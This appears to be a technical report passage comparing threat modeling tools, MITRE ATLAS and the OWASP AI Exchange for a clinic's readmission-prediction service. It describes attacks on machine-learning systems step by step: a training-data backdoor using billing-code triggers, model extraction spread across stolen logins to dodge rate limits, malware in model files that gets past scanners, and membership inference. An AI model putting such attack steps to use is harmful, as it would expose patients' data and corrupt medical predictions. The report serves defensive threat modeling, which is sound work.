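Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool is a Windows program for drawing data flow diagrams. OWASP's *Threat Model Library* lists it as free but proprietary. Users can still change its rules, which come in a template that defines the types of element a user can draw, the properties of each type and the conditions for each threat. A condition covers one interaction, which is a data flow and the elements at its two ends. It can require, for example, that the source is a store, the target is a process and the flow crosses a trust boundary. In the clinic example, flow 6 from the registry to the prediction service would meet that condition. The program sorts the resulting threats by STRIDE category, and the analyst decides what to do about each one.

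pytm is an open-source OWASP project in which the user describes the system as a short Python program. For the clinic example, the program would declare the 15 elements and the trust boundaries, then set properties such as the protocol of each flow. When the program runs, pytm tests the conditions in its threat file against every element of the right kind. One threat in the file is a buffer overflow through environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to a program. It applies to a process that uses environment variables, doesn't sanitise its input and doesn't check the input's bounds. If the training job fits that description, the overflow appears in the report with advice on how to prevent it.

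Threagile is also open source. The user describes the system in YAML, a plain-text format, and the program runs a set of risk rules over the file. *An Analysis of Open-source Automated Threat Modeling Tools* (Tan and Garg, 2022) reports that Threagile collects more detail than an ordinary data flow diagram contains, such as each component's technology and type of encryption. Its rules can therefore be more selective. However, Tufts University's *Threat Modeling Tools* criticises Threagile for presenting an overwhelmingly long list of suggestions that can't be filtered.

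Because pytm and Threagile work from text files, a team can keep the threat model beside the source code and review changes to both together. pytm can warn when the threat-model script and the code it describes were last edited too many days apart. That warning would not be triggered by an important change in the clinic example, because the service can retrain its machine-learning model on new patients without anyone editing the code.

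Conditions like the one for the buffer overflow test for a missing safeguard. This works well for ordinary weaknesses, but not for attacks that a clinic can carry out through permitted queries. A rule can catch these attacks only if it uses facts about the model, such as its training data and how precise its outputs are.

### Machine learning in the supplied rules

Version 1.4.1 of pytm, from 1 November 2026, includes 114 threats. Of these, 105 concern ordinary software, such as buffer overflows, cross-site scripting and hard-coded credentials, and nine concern language models and agents. The nine include "Training Data Poisoning" (LLM04) and "Sensitive Information Disclosure Through Output" (LLM08). LLM08 is close to membership inference and model inversion but doesn't name either. None of the 114 titles mentions a model file or a prediction service.

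Even LLM04 is unlikely to appear in a report on the clinic example. pytm applies each threat only to certain kinds of element. In *fix* (rajanpanth, 2026), a proposed change to pytm, a contributor counts eight threats that apply to the LLM element, and LLM04 is almost certainly one of them. The readmission model isn't a language model, so an accurate description would represent the training job and the prediction service as ordinary processes, to which LLM04 would not apply. Declaring the prediction service an LLM might make LLM04 appear, but it would also add prompt injection and jailbreaking, which make no sense for a model that reads numbers from a table. It would be better to copy LLM04 into a custom threat file, change its target to processes and write a condition that selects the training job.

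The choice of element types has already caused trouble within pytm. When volkthienpreecha (2026) proposed a threat about how agents launch tools, a maintainer asked whether it belonged to the agent rather than the language model. pytm now has a separate Agent element, but it has none for a training job or for any model other than a language model.

These recent additions complicate an earlier finding. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) reported that none of the popular tools it considered focused on AI systems. It named Microsoft's tool, CAIRIS, Threatspec, SDElements and Tutamen. The paper noted that some of these tools allowed custom threat libraries, but none supplied a taxonomy of AI threats or a method for finding them. The researchers built ThreatFinderAI, a tool designed around AI components, to fill this gap.

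The finding still holds for pytm if "focus" is the test, since only nine of its 114 threats concern AI. But some general-purpose tools do contain AI threats. Von der Assen and colleagues didn't name pytm, and its AI threats seem to be newer than version 1.3.1, because OWASP's release notes up to that version don't mention them. Threat Dragon had PLOT4ai's categories by November 2023, but not its cards.

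### Microsoft's list of failure modes

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a joint document from Microsoft and Harvard, lists 11 ways an attacker can make a machine-learning system fail and six ways it can fail without an attacker. The first five attacks on the list are perturbation (evasion), poisoning, model inversion, membership inference and model stealing.

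The document also records whether each attack violates the traditional notion of authorised access. None of the five does, and in each the attacker uses the system much as a legitimate user would. The four that do violate it include compromising a model while someone downloads it, which in the clinic example would happen on flow 4.

Siva Kumar and colleagues illustrate each attack with published research. In one example, researchers recovered a credit-risk model from the online service BigML with 1,150 queries in under ten minutes. In another, poisoning 8% of a medical dataset changed the recommended dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, by 75% for half of the patients. The example for membership inference is less helpful because it describes predicting a patient's main procedure from age, gender and hospital, not finding out whether the patient's record was in the training data.

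Siva Kumar and colleagues also tested an early version of the list with its intended readers. Software developers and lawyers frequently interpreted the new failure modes as traditional attacks such as data exfiltration (copying data out of a system). This is some evidence that a general prompt such as "information disclosure" isn't enough.

Microsoft gave its engineers the list of failure modes as documents, which changed the company's process but not its diagramming program. Siva Kumar and colleagues tell engineers to browse the failure modes, then consult a separate threat-model document and rate each weakness's severity with a "bug bar". They report that every engineer at Microsoft who builds machine-learning systems now has such a threat model.

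Five years later, Microsoft's AI guidance had apparently still not become rules in the tool. Von der Assen and colleagues treated the guidance as a knowledge base and listed the Threat Modeling Tool among those without an AI taxonomy. Siva Kumar and colleagues had promised to add failure modes to their list as researchers found them, so the list could grow without any change to the tool. Someone with a newer template can search it for "training data" or "membership inference" before starting a diagram.

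### Extending the tools from security to privacy

Membership inference is a privacy threat, and Tan and Garg, both at the American telecommunications company Comcast, studied whether security tools can be extended to cover privacy. Their study appeared in the USENIX magazine *;login:* in February 2022. They searched the web for open-source tools that could handle any type of system and produce a threat report, and found six: CAIRIS, Threats Manager Studio, Threatspec, pytm, Threat Dragon and Threagile. Microsoft's tool didn't qualify because it isn't open source.

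They scored each tool on five criteria:

- how complex its rules can be
- whether users can add threats
- how easily it fits into a team's work
- how it detects and classifies security threats
- whether it covers privacy or could feasibly be changed to do so

Threagile had the highest total, 4, and CAIRIS the lowest, −4. Threagile did well on everything except ease of use, because people who don't know YAML have to learn it first. Its rules are written in Go, and a team can add rules and new attributes for them to check. CAIRIS scored negatively on custom threats and privacy. Tan and Garg found its interface so opaque that they struggled to see how anyone would integrate a privacy framework.

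The scores are a reasonable guide to which tools are easy to extend, but not to which find the right threats. Tan and Garg based their ratings on documentation, source code and trials with a simple dummy system, and they describe the ratings as subjective. They recommend running the tools on a real system that already has a conventional threat model, then comparing the results.

Tan and Garg's criteria also don't cover whether a tool supports rules that connect several elements, which membership inference requires. The criteria distinguish simple rules, which depend on an element's type, from complex rules, which check its attributes.

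### A rule for membership inference

Suppose the team wants a warning whenever a store of personal data feeds a training job whose model gives outsiders confidence scores, which are numbers that show how sure the model is. In the clinic example, the confidence score is the predicted probability of readmission.

The facts that trigger the warning are spread across the diagram, so the rule has to follow a path of five elements and the four flows between them. The training data store holds the personal data. Flow 3 takes the data to the training job, flow 5 takes the trained model to the registry, flow 6 takes the model to the prediction service, and flow 8 takes the scores to the clinics.

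A shorter rule would give false warnings. Suppose clinics use a second service from the same company to predict when their wheelchairs will need repair, and its model is trained on maintenance logs. Both services return confidence scores to outsiders, so a rule that checks only the last flow would warn about both. A rule that checks only flow 3 would also warn about a model that nobody outside the company can query.

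pytm can express the whole path. Each element has lists of its incoming and outgoing flows, and each flow has a source, a destination (which pytm calls a "sink") and the data it carries. pytm's documentation shows conditions that search these lists. For this rule, the team would apply the threat to data flows and use a condition like the following, joined into one line in the threat file:

```
target.sink.oneOf(ExternalEntity)
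and any(d.name == 'confidence score' for d in target.data)
and any(
    feed.source.oneOf(Datastore) and d.isPII
    for load in target.source.inputs
    if any(m.name == 'trained model' for m in load.data)
    for save in load.source.inputs
    if any(m.name == 'trained model' for m in save.data)
    for feed in save.source.inputs
    for d in feed.data
)
```

Here `target` is the flow under test. For flow 8, the first two lines hold because the clinics are an external entity and the flow carries confidence scores. The rest of the condition traces the model back to its training data. Flows 6 and 7 both enter the prediction service, but only flow 6 carries a trained model, so `load` is flow 6. Flow 6 comes from the registry, and `save` is flow 5, which runs from the training job to the registry. The training job receives flows 3 and 4. Flow 3 starts at a data store and carries personal data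 (`isPII` means "is personally identifiable information"), so pytm reports the threat on flow 8. For the wheelchair service, the search ends at the maintenance logs and finds no personal data.

The condition depends on consistent names. If somebody calls the data on flow 5 "readmission model", the search fails and the report does not show the failure. Custom conditions should avoid the LLM class until the team has tested it, because rajanpanth found in August 2026 that naming the class caused an error. pytm runs conditions as Python code, so its documentation warns that an attacker who can change the threat file can run code on the user's machine. A team that borrows AI threats from elsewhere should read them before running pytm.

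The rule also fixes the number of steps. If the company adds a process that checks each model between the registry and the prediction service, the path grows by one element and the rule misses it. A more robust version would search backwards through any number of flows. That is awkward to write as a single condition, but the system description is a Python program, so the team can put the search there. The search must keep track of the elements it has visited, because the clinics send queries to the prediction service and receive its answers, and the search would otherwise follow that loop forever.

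Threagile is better suited to the longer search because a custom rule is a Go program that can examine the whole threat model. The team would add attributes for "trains a model" and "returns confidence scores", then write a function that follows the data flows. They would need someone who knows Go.

Microsoft's template can't express the path because each condition covers only one interaction. The team could add a property to the prediction service, "model trained on personal data", and write a rule for flow 8 that checks it. The rule would work only because the analyst had already followed the path by hand. If the company later retrained the wheelchair model on patient records, someone would have to remember to change the property.

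| Tool | What a custom rule can examine | The membership inference rule |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool | One flow and the elements at its ends | Only if the analyst records where the training data came from |
| pytm | An element or flow, and others reached from it | Yes, for a path of fixed length; longer searches go in the Python program |
| Threagile | The whole model | Yes, for a path of any length |

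In all of the tools, the rule would fail to flag a service that returns only "high risk" or "low risk", although an attacker can still compare those answers with patients' actual outcomes. The rule also puts its warning on flow 8 rather than at the training job, where the team would apply differential privacy. A second rule could follow the same path forwards and put a warning at the training job.

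### Coverage as supplied

The tools do much less without custom rules. The table also includes grades for Microsoft's list of failure modes, which has no rules but covers the same topics.

| Attack | Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool | pytm 1.4.1 | Threagile | Microsoft's failure modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Prompted | Named | Prompted | Named |
| Model theft | Prompted | Prompted | Prompted | Named |
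| Membership inference | Prompted | Prompted | Absent | Named |
| Evasion | Prompted | Prompted | Absent | Named |
| Model inversion | Prompted | Prompted | Absent | Named |

pytm earns "named" for data poisoning because LLM04 is in its threat list, even though the clinic example is unlikely to trigger it. An analyst can print the full list and find it there. The other four grades rest on more general titles. "Reverse Engineering" could lead an expert to model theft, "Input Data Manipulation" to evasion, and LLM08 to the two privacy attacks.

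The grades for Microsoft's tool and Threagile are provisional because they are based on the kinds of threat each tool produces, not on a check of every current rule. Microsoft's tool sorts threats by STRIDE, so it gets the same grades as Threat Dragon's STRIDE prompts, with the same doubt about evasion. Threagile reports technical risks in particular components. A warning that the training data or the registry lacks protection would lead an expert to ask who could alter the records or copy the model. But if the prediction service has a login and an encrypted connection, a rule that looks for missing safeguards produces no warning and gives the analyst no reason to consider membership inference, evasion or model inversion.

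## MITRE ATLAS: a matrix of attack techniques

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is a free catalogue of ways to attack AI systems, maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government. pytm and Threagile look for weak points in a description of the system, whereas ATLAS is organised by what attackers want at each stage and how they get it. It has no drawing surface or rules, so a designer has to work out by hand which entries apply to which part of a diagram. But it includes all five attacks and records how good the evidence is that anyone has carried out each one.

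### From the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix to monthly releases

ATLAS began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. MITRE launched the ATLAS website in June 2021. The release notes, MITRE's *June 2021* (2021), list 30 techniques and 13 case studies. MITRE took 14 of the 16 tactics from ATT&CK, its broader catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) adds two case studies, one on backdoors in mobile apps and one on confusing an antivirus program's neural network.

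ATLAS grew slowly for four years and then quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) reports 66 techniques and 33 case studies for September 2025. LatticeFlow's *MITRE / ATLAS*, a vendor's page, gives the counts for a later version, 5.4.0. AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a third-party copy of the May 2026 data, reports 101 techniques, which probably excludes sub-techniques because its sample list contains only top-level ones.

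| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| Version 5.4.0 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 16 | 101 | | |

MITRE added 35 techniques in the eight months to May 2026, about as many as in the four years before (36). Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started with its member companies in 2024, partly explains the increase. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit the project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. They also report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases.

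Little of this growth applies to the clinic example. All 15 techniques and sub-techniques that MITRE added in September 2025 concern language models or agents. The entries for data poisoning, model extraction, membership inference, evasion and model inversion all date from May 2021, so even an old copy of ATLAS lists these five attacks. The newer releases add the evidence levels and more detail on what can go wrong with a downloaded model.

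ATLAS is released frequently, and a technique's name may change within weeks. The technique called "Poison Training Data" in AICSR's copy of the May data is called "Training Data Poisoning" in the July 2026 release, with a rewritten description and the same number. A team that cites ATLAS in a threat model should therefore record the technique's number and the release.

### Tactics, techniques and case studies

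The matrix has one column for each tactic, with the techniques that serve it listed underneath. The July 2026 release, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), has 16 tactics. Fourteen have a counterpart in ATT&CK, such as Initial Access (getting in), Persistence (staying in) and Exfiltration (getting data out). The other two are specific to AI:

- AI Model Access: gaining some way to reach the model, which can mean anything from sending it queries to knowing its internals completely
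- AI Attack Staging: preparing an attack on the model, for example by training a substitute, poisoning the target or crafting inputs

Each ATLAS technique has a number, and three more digits mark a sub-technique. For example, AML.T0024 is "Exfiltration via AI Inference API". An inference API is the interface through which clients send queries and receive answers. In the clinic example, it is the prediction service with flows 7 and 8. The technique has three sub-techniques: Infer Training Data Membership, Invert AI Model and Extract AI Model. ATLAS gives each its own entry with a short description of how it works.

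ATLAS also lists mitigations (countermeasures) and case studies. A case study breaks an incident or exercise into steps and links them to techniques. The examples on the technique pages come from these steps, so a reader can look up a technique and see who used it.

"LLM Jacking" (AML.CS0030) shows why the links between steps are useful, although it concerns language models. Two technique entries draw on the case or on reports about it by the security company Sysdig. The attackers begin with stolen credentials for a cloud account, which ATLAS would call Valid Accounts (AML.T0012). They then find out which AI services the account can reach (Cloud Service Discovery, AML.T0075), and MITRE lists ten providers whose models the attackers' tools check for. Next, they resell access to the account through a proxy service (AI Service Proxies, AML.T0008.005). Buyers can use that access for a large model-extraction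 campaign, spreading queries across many accounts and several cloud platforms. MITRE notes that this mixture of traffic makes the campaign hard to detect and block.

The last step matters for the clinic example. A natural defence against the 41-query theft of the logistic regression is to limit how many odd queries one clinic can send. But if the service has twelve clients and an attacker has stolen a login from each, the attacker needs to send at most four of the 41 queries from any one login. A per-client limit would never trigger, and someone reading the log would find the theft only by comparing queries across all twelve clinics. An analyst who worked only from the diagram, which puts every clinic in one box, would probably not think of this attack.

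### How good the evidence is

Since September 2025, each technique has had a maturity level, which MITRE defines as the level of evidence behind its use:

| Level | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Feasible | Researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting |
| Demonstrated | A red team (people who attack a system in order to test it) or a demonstration has shown that it works on a realistic system |
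| Realized | A real attacker has used it in an incident |

Cunningham and Dotter describe a website filter that lets users sort by these levels. The July 2026 release has 77 top-level techniques numbered from AML.T0000 to AML.T0090. Of these, 37 are realized, 36 are demonstrated and four are feasible: discovering a model's family, running up the victim's bills, flooding a system with junk detections, and extracting a language model's system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). This split largely matches ATLAS's stated aim of recording real-world observations and realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups (Civic Tech Field Guide, *MITRE ATLAS*).

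The proportions look different for the five attacks.

| Attack | Main entry in ATLAS | Maturity | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | AML.T0020, Training Data Poisoning | Realized | Named |
| Model theft | AML.T0024.002, Extract AI Model; AML.T0025, Exfiltration via Cyber Means (for the file) | Realized | Named |
| Membership inference | AML.T0024.000, Infer Training Data Membership | Feasible | Named |
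| Evasion | AML.T0015, Evade AI Model | Realized | Named |
| Model inversion | AML.T0024.001, Invert AI Model | Feasible | Named |

Both privacy attacks are at the lowest level, so a team that filtered ATLAS down to realized techniques would never see them. It would be a mistake for a clinic to leave membership inference for later on that basis, because the evidence would look much the same if the attack were common. The victim can't pick out the attacker's queries in the log. If each attack had a 1% chance of becoming publicly known, the chance that none of a hundred attacks did would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Stolen models and poisoned chatbots are more likely to be discovered, because somebody starts selling a copy or the chatbot misbehaves in public.

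The levels also depend on how MITRE divides up the entries. AML.T0024 is rated realized because attackers have extracted models, but two of its three sub-techniques are rated only feasible. Someone who read only the top-level entry would think that membership inference has happened in the wild. "Extract LLM System Prompt" (AML.T0056) is rated feasible, while "System Prompt" (AML.T0069.002) is rated demonstrated, even though it covers discovering the same instructions.

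Elsewhere the levels are informative, as with the five ATLAS sub-techniques for crafting evasion inputs. Only Manual Modification (AML.T0043.003) is classed as realized. The attacker changes an input by hand, guided by trial and error or knowledge of the model. A clinic that leaves two past admissions out of a query is also doing this. The other four sub-techniques, white-box optimisation, black-box optimisation, transfer from a substitute model and backdoor triggers, are classed as demonstrated. This agrees with the phishing study that Vassilev and colleagues cite, where the attackers also used crude methods.

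Attacks on the pretrained model that arrives through flow 4 differ in a similar way. Embed Malware (AML.T0018.002), hiding ordinary malicious code in a model file, is realized. Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000), changing the model's weights so that it misbehaves, is demonstrated. Much of the academic work is about poisoning, but a team with one afternoon for flow 4 should probably spend it on embedded malware, since loading a file in an unsafe format such as pickle can run whatever code the attacker put there. Scanning the file helps, but MITRE also lists a realized technique for getting past scanners, Corrupt AI Model (AML.T0076). The attacker breaks the file so that the scanner can't read it to the end, and the malicious code runs before the loading fails. Using a format that can't contain code avoids the problem.

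### Three attacks traced through the matrix

NIST's index has one number for a backdoor planted through training data. ATLAS splits the same attack across several entries because it numbers each step an attacker takes. For example, a clinic that wants to avoid paying for follow-up care might plant a backdoor that makes a model rate certain patients as low risk.

1. The clinic reads the company's papers and blog posts to learn what kind of model it uses (AML.T0000, Search Open Technical Databases).
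2. It sends doctored patient records through flow 1. All of them have the same odd combination of billing codes (AML.T0020, Training Data Poisoning).
3. The training job learns to associate the codes with low risk. MITRE counts training on poisoned data as one way to poison a model (AML.T0018.000).
4. When the service releases the new model, the clinic sends one invented patient with the codes through flow 7 and looks at the answer (AML.T0042, Verify Attack).
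5. It adds the codes to the queries for real patients (AML.T0043.004, Insert Backdoor Trigger), and the model gives them low scores (AML.T0015, Evade AI Model).

Writing the attack out in steps shows several chances to stop it. The company could publish less about the model, compare each clinic's records with the others' before training, and test the finished model on unusual combinations of codes. MITRE warns that step 4, verification, may be hard to detect because it needs so few queries.

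A designer has to read the entries loosely. AML.T0020 describes attackers who gain access to a training pipeline and poison the data directly, or who introduce poisoned data through a compromised supplier. The hostile clinic does neither, so a designer who took the wording literally would conclude that a good login system deals with the threat. The entry for backdoor triggers describes a "perceptual" trigger, which suits images and sounds better than billing codes.

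The matrix covers two routes to model theft. In one, an attacker who wants the model file might log in with stolen credentials (AML.T0012), look for models and datasets on the company's systems (AML.T0007, Discover AI Artifacts), gather them (AML.T0035, AI Artifact Collection) and copy them out (AML.T0025). ATLAS mentions model registries by name in its description of Lateral Movement, the tactic of moving between systems inside the victim's network. NIST's index leaves out this whole route as conventional hacking. ATLAS is more useful here for the clinic example, because the registry needs protection however the attack is classified.

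The other route requires only a client's access to the model (AML.T0040, AI Model Inference API Access). The attacker may first check whether the service returns more than users need, such as exact scores (AML.T0063, Discover AI Model Outputs). They then collect the model's answers and train a copy on them.

ATLAS has two entries for that last step, with largely the same wording. Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002) applies when the attacker wants the model itself, for instance to avoid paying for each query. Train Proxy via Replication (AML.T0005.001) applies when the attacker wants a substitute for preparing another attack, such as evasion. ATLAS lists the first as realized and the second as demonstrated. The two look identical in the clinic's log, and rounding the probabilities hinders both, so the designer can treat them as one threat. The distinction still matters when estimating harm, because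 a company that doesn't value its model as property, perhaps because it's only a logistic regression, may still care that a copy makes evasion easy.

Membership inference has the shortest path. The attacker queries the model through their ordinary access (AML.T0040) and infers membership from the answer (AML.T0024.000). The harm falls on an individual, which ATLAS records as User Harm (AML.T0048.003). An attacker who wants better accuracy can also train shadow models, for which MITRE refers to the replication technique above. The company could observe three of the backdoor's five steps, but here it could observe only a query that looks like any other, so there is very little to intercept. This again suggests differential privacy as the defence.

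### From the clinic diagram to a list of techniques

Each ATLAS technique has a tag for the kind of system it concerns: predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI or "enterprise", meaning ordinary computing. A designer can use these tags to make an initial selection of techniques, but no entry in ATLAS states which kind of diagram element it applies to.

Of the 77 techniques up to AML.T0090, 24 apply only to generative or agentic systems, and the clinic example can drop them. Another 30 apply to predictive systems, and the remaining 23 have only the enterprise tag. That leaves 53 techniques. The newest entries have numbers above AML.T0090 and need the same treatment. Since MITRE publishes the whole catalogue as a data file, a short Python script can produce the list:

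```
import yaml

with open("ATLAS-2026.07.yaml", encoding="utf-8") as f:
    techniques = yaml.safe_load(f)["techniques"]

wanted = {"Predictive AI", "Enterprise"}
for number, t in techniques.items():
    if wanted & set(t["platforms"]):
        print(number, t["maturity"], t["name"])
```

The script also prints sub-techniques. Older examples, such as those in the project description reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *mitre-atlas/atlas-data*, read the techniques from a list called "matrices". The July file has no such list, so scripts copied from those examples need a small change.

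The tag describes the target system, not the people who build it. Publish Hallucinated Entities (AML.T0060), for example, has only the generative and agentic tags. In this attack, someone registers a software package under a name that language models tend to make up, and waits for a programmer to install it. The readmission model is not a language model, but its engineers may well use one to write code. The entry on compromised AI software (AML.T0010.001) covers the same danger and has the predictive tag, so the filter does no harm in this case.

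Attackers carry out about a dozen of the 53 remaining techniques before any contact with the service. Renting servers, opening accounts and downloading attack software do not fit on the clinic diagram, and the company can do little about them. The reconnaissance techniques are still worth reading. An attacker who read in a blog post that the service uses logistic regression on 40 features would know that 41 exact answers are enough to recover the model.

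The designer then has to place what is left. With 15 elements and roughly 40 techniques there are about 600 combinations, so it makes more sense to take each technique once and ask where on the diagram it could happen. For the clinic example, the most important results are these:

| Part of the diagram | Techniques | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics and flow 1 | AML.T0020, Training Data Poisoning | Realized |
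| | AML.T0012, Valid Accounts | Realized |
| Model hub and flow 4 | AML.T0010.003, AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model | Realized |
| | AML.T0018.002, Embed Malware | Realized |
| | AML.T0018.000, Poison AI Model | Demonstrated |
| | AML.T0074, Masquerading | Realized |
| Ingestion and labelling | AML.T0010.002, AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data | Realized |
| Training data, flows 2 and 3 | AML.T0059, Erode Dataset Integrity | Demonstrated |
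| | AML.T0035, AI Artifact Collection | Realized |
| Training job | AML.T0010.001, AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Software | Realized |
| Registry, flows 5 and 6 | AML.T0007, Discover AI Artifacts | Demonstrated |
| | AML.T0025, Exfiltration via Cyber Means | Realized |
| Prediction service and flow 7 | AML.T0015, Evade AI Model | Realized |
| | AML.T0029, Denial of AI Service | Demonstrated |
| Prediction service and flow 8 | AML.T0063, Discover AI Model Outputs | Demonstrated |
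| | AML.T0024.000, Infer Training Data Membership | Feasible |
| | AML.T0024.001, Invert AI Model | Feasible |
| | AML.T0024.002, Extract AI Model | Realized |

Two of these rows would change what the team asks about the system. Under Masquerading, MITRE describes attackers who take over a name on a public hub after its owner has deleted or renamed it. A training job that fetches the model by name then downloads the attacker's version without any warning. The diagram shows flow 4 as a single arrow and doesn't show that someone else can take control of its source. The team can prevent this by having the training job request an exact version and check that it received the expected file.

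According to the entry on compromised data, companies often hire outside services to label private datasets, and an attacker can poison the data by changing the labels at such a service. If the company in the clinic example later hires a contractor to do its labelling, the team needs to add an external entity and a boundary to the diagram, and can no longer assume that attackers have no control over the labels.

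STRIDE led to the same parts of the diagram with 54 prompts, and it was quicker to apply because the convention decides which prompt goes where, while the analyst has to judge where each ATLAS technique belongs. ATLAS gives more detail, however. For flow 8, it describes how somebody could use prediction scores to infer whether a record was in the training data, where STRIDE offers two words. A sensible order is to draw the diagram in Threat Dragon, go through STRIDE for the ordinary weaknesses, and then use ATLAS for everything that touches the model or its data. Putting the ATLAS number in each threat's title makes the technique easy to look up again.

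MITRE's own tools help with record-keeping. The ATLAS Navigator is a web application that offers "basic navigation and annotation" of the matrix, according to MITRE's list of projects on GitHub. A designer can mark the techniques that apply, add notes such as "flow 8" or "registry", and save the result as a layer. MITRE's *July 2022* (2022) announces downloadable layers that highlight the techniques in each case study. Comparing one of these with the clinic's layer would show which techniques from a known attack the team has marked. The Navigator has no information about the diagram, so it won't suggest a technique because the diagram contains a training job.

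Cunningham and Dotter describe the newer Knowledge Graph as an interactive way to explore and query the catalogue. In May 2026 they were still planning an AI agent that would use it as a source, and MITRE's GitHub list now includes an agent that answers questions about ATLAS. Such an agent could save time on a question like "which techniques need only query access?" Somebody who knows the service would still have to decide whether the agent's answers about ATLAS apply to it.

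Rule-based tools could do some of the placing. A team that uses pytm could copy the 18 entries in the table into a custom threat file, with the ATLAS number as the identifier and MITRE's text as the description. The team would have to write the conditions itself, and the membership inference rule shows how much work one condition can take. But it would only have to write them once and could reuse them for every later diagram.

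Secure AI has also begun to produce material for testing defences. According to Cunningham and Dotter, this material includes guidance and playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems, with plans to connect them to Caldera, MITRE's program for running simulated attacks. The first scenarios are prompt injections against company chatbots, so a team that wants to rehearse the theft of a readmission model will have to write its own scenario.

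The consultancy Thoughtworks rates ATLAS as "Assess", its label for things worth looking into. Thoughtworks argues in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) that teams without a shared vocabulary overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. A shared vocabulary does help, particularly when the people who run the prediction service and the people who train the model use different words for the same attack. But ATLAS does not prevent a checkbox exercise, because a team can mark off 53 techniques without checking how many decimal places the service returns.

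### Attacks that ATLAS covers poorly or not at all

All five attacks have entries, so harder cases are needed to find where the catalogue stops. Five related attacks make a reasonable test.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Closest entry in the July 2026 release |
|---|---|---|
| Property inference | Learns a general fact about the training data, such as the share of patients with diabetes | Covered by AML.T0024.000, which includes "global characteristics" of the data |
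| Attribute inference | Infers a sensitive field in a known person's record | AML.T0024.001 comes close, but no entry under AML.T0024 names it |
| Prompt stealing | Obtains the instructions given to a language model | AML.T0056 and AML.T0069.002, for system prompts |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Trains a model further so that it misbehaves | Mentioned in AML.T0018.000 and AML.T0054 |
| Rowhammer | Flips bits in a computer's memory by reading neighbouring cells over and over | None up to AML.T0090; the hardware entry, AML.T0010.000, is about the supply chain |

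ATLAS includes property inference, theft of system prompts and adversarial fine-tuning, but two of them are hard to find. A search for "property inference" in the technique names returns nothing, because MITRE placed it in the description of membership inference. Comparing lists of names will therefore produce false gaps, so it is safer to search the descriptions in the data file.

Attribute inference is the gap that matters for the clinic example, where it is a more plausible threat than full reconstruction. The model inversion entry refers to reconstructing the data of "sensitive features", which could lead an expert to think of attribute inference. By the standard used for the five attacks, attribute inference would therefore count as prompted.

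Rowhammer requires the attacker to run code on the same physical machine as the model. This is unlikely for a company that hosts its own prediction service, and conventional security guards against most ways of gaining that access. Rowhammer's absence from ATLAS therefore matters little in the clinic example.

ATLAS also has a less obvious gap concerning the registry. It files membership inference and model inversion under exfiltration through the inference API, and its entry on inversion describes an attack that depends on confidence scores. But a thief who has the model file can also attack the privacy of the training data, often more effectively, because they can see the parameters and run unlimited queries unobserved. The entries on stealing artifacts and on full access to a model mention economic harm and preparing evasion attacks, but not patients' privacy. A designer who follows ATLAS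 from the registry will therefore record a theft of intellectual property and may miss the breach of privacy. The label "derived from patient records", suggested above for the Threat Dragon diagram, marks this privacy risk.

Gaps like these arise partly because ATLAS catalogues attacks that have been observed or demonstrated. It therefore lags behind the research, and its coverage is weakest where attacks go unnoticed. Its coverage also depends on who contributes. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for taking part in Secure AI. Five are banks, several sell security products, and one, HCA Healthcare, runs hospitals. Their incidents are more likely to reach ATLAS than those of a company with twelve hospital clients, and banks have little reason to worry about someone learning who is in a dataset of heart-failure patients.

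The division between what ATLAS and ATT&CK cover is also changing. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes the October 2026 release of ATT&CK, which adds techniques that target or use AI. A team that protects an AI service within a larger company network will need both catalogues. ATLAS gives the matching ATT&CK number for many of its enterprise techniques, such as T1078 for Valid Accounts, so security staff who monitor the rest of the network can treat a stolen clinic login as the same event in both.

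## OWASP AI Exchange: selecting threats by how the model is built and used

The designer in the clinic example had to place 53 ATLAS techniques by hand. The OWASP AI Exchange, a free online guide to AI security, offers a quicker way to shorten such a list. The team answers a dozen questions, such as who trains the model and whether the training data are sensitive, and uses the answers to decide which threats to keep. Each remaining threat links to countermeasures, which OWASP calls controls.

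Rob van der Veer of the Dutch company Software Improvement Group founded the project in 2022 and is still its lead editor. He runs it with Aruneesh Salhotra and Behnaz Karimi, and OWASP credits 83 people from 25 countries with shaping it. The guide is 383 pages long, according to the home page, OWASP's *AI Exchange*. It covers all types of AI, including linear regression and hand-written rules. Its CC0 licence lets anyone copy the text without crediting the source, so a team could paste it into a pytm threat file.

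OWASP's *0. AI Security Overview* claims that the Exchange represents the consensus on AI security. The project does have links to standards bodies. OWASP reports contributing 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security, and 70 to the draft security standard for the EU AI Act. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation that works with the project, describes van der Veer as co-editor of the EU standard.

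The Exchange's text changes constantly, including the names of threats and controls. "Threats through use" are now "input threats", and the control called "detect odd input" in the OWASP snapshot of August 2025 had become "anomalous input handling" a year later. A team that cites the Exchange should record the date or keep a copy of the PDF.

### Three types of threat and a matrix

OWASP divides threats by how the attacker reaches the system:

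- development-time threats, such as data poisoning, which arise while the company gathers data and trains or obtains the model
- input threats, such as evasion, which an attacker carries out by using the model
- other runtime threats, which target the running system by some other route, such as breaking into the server

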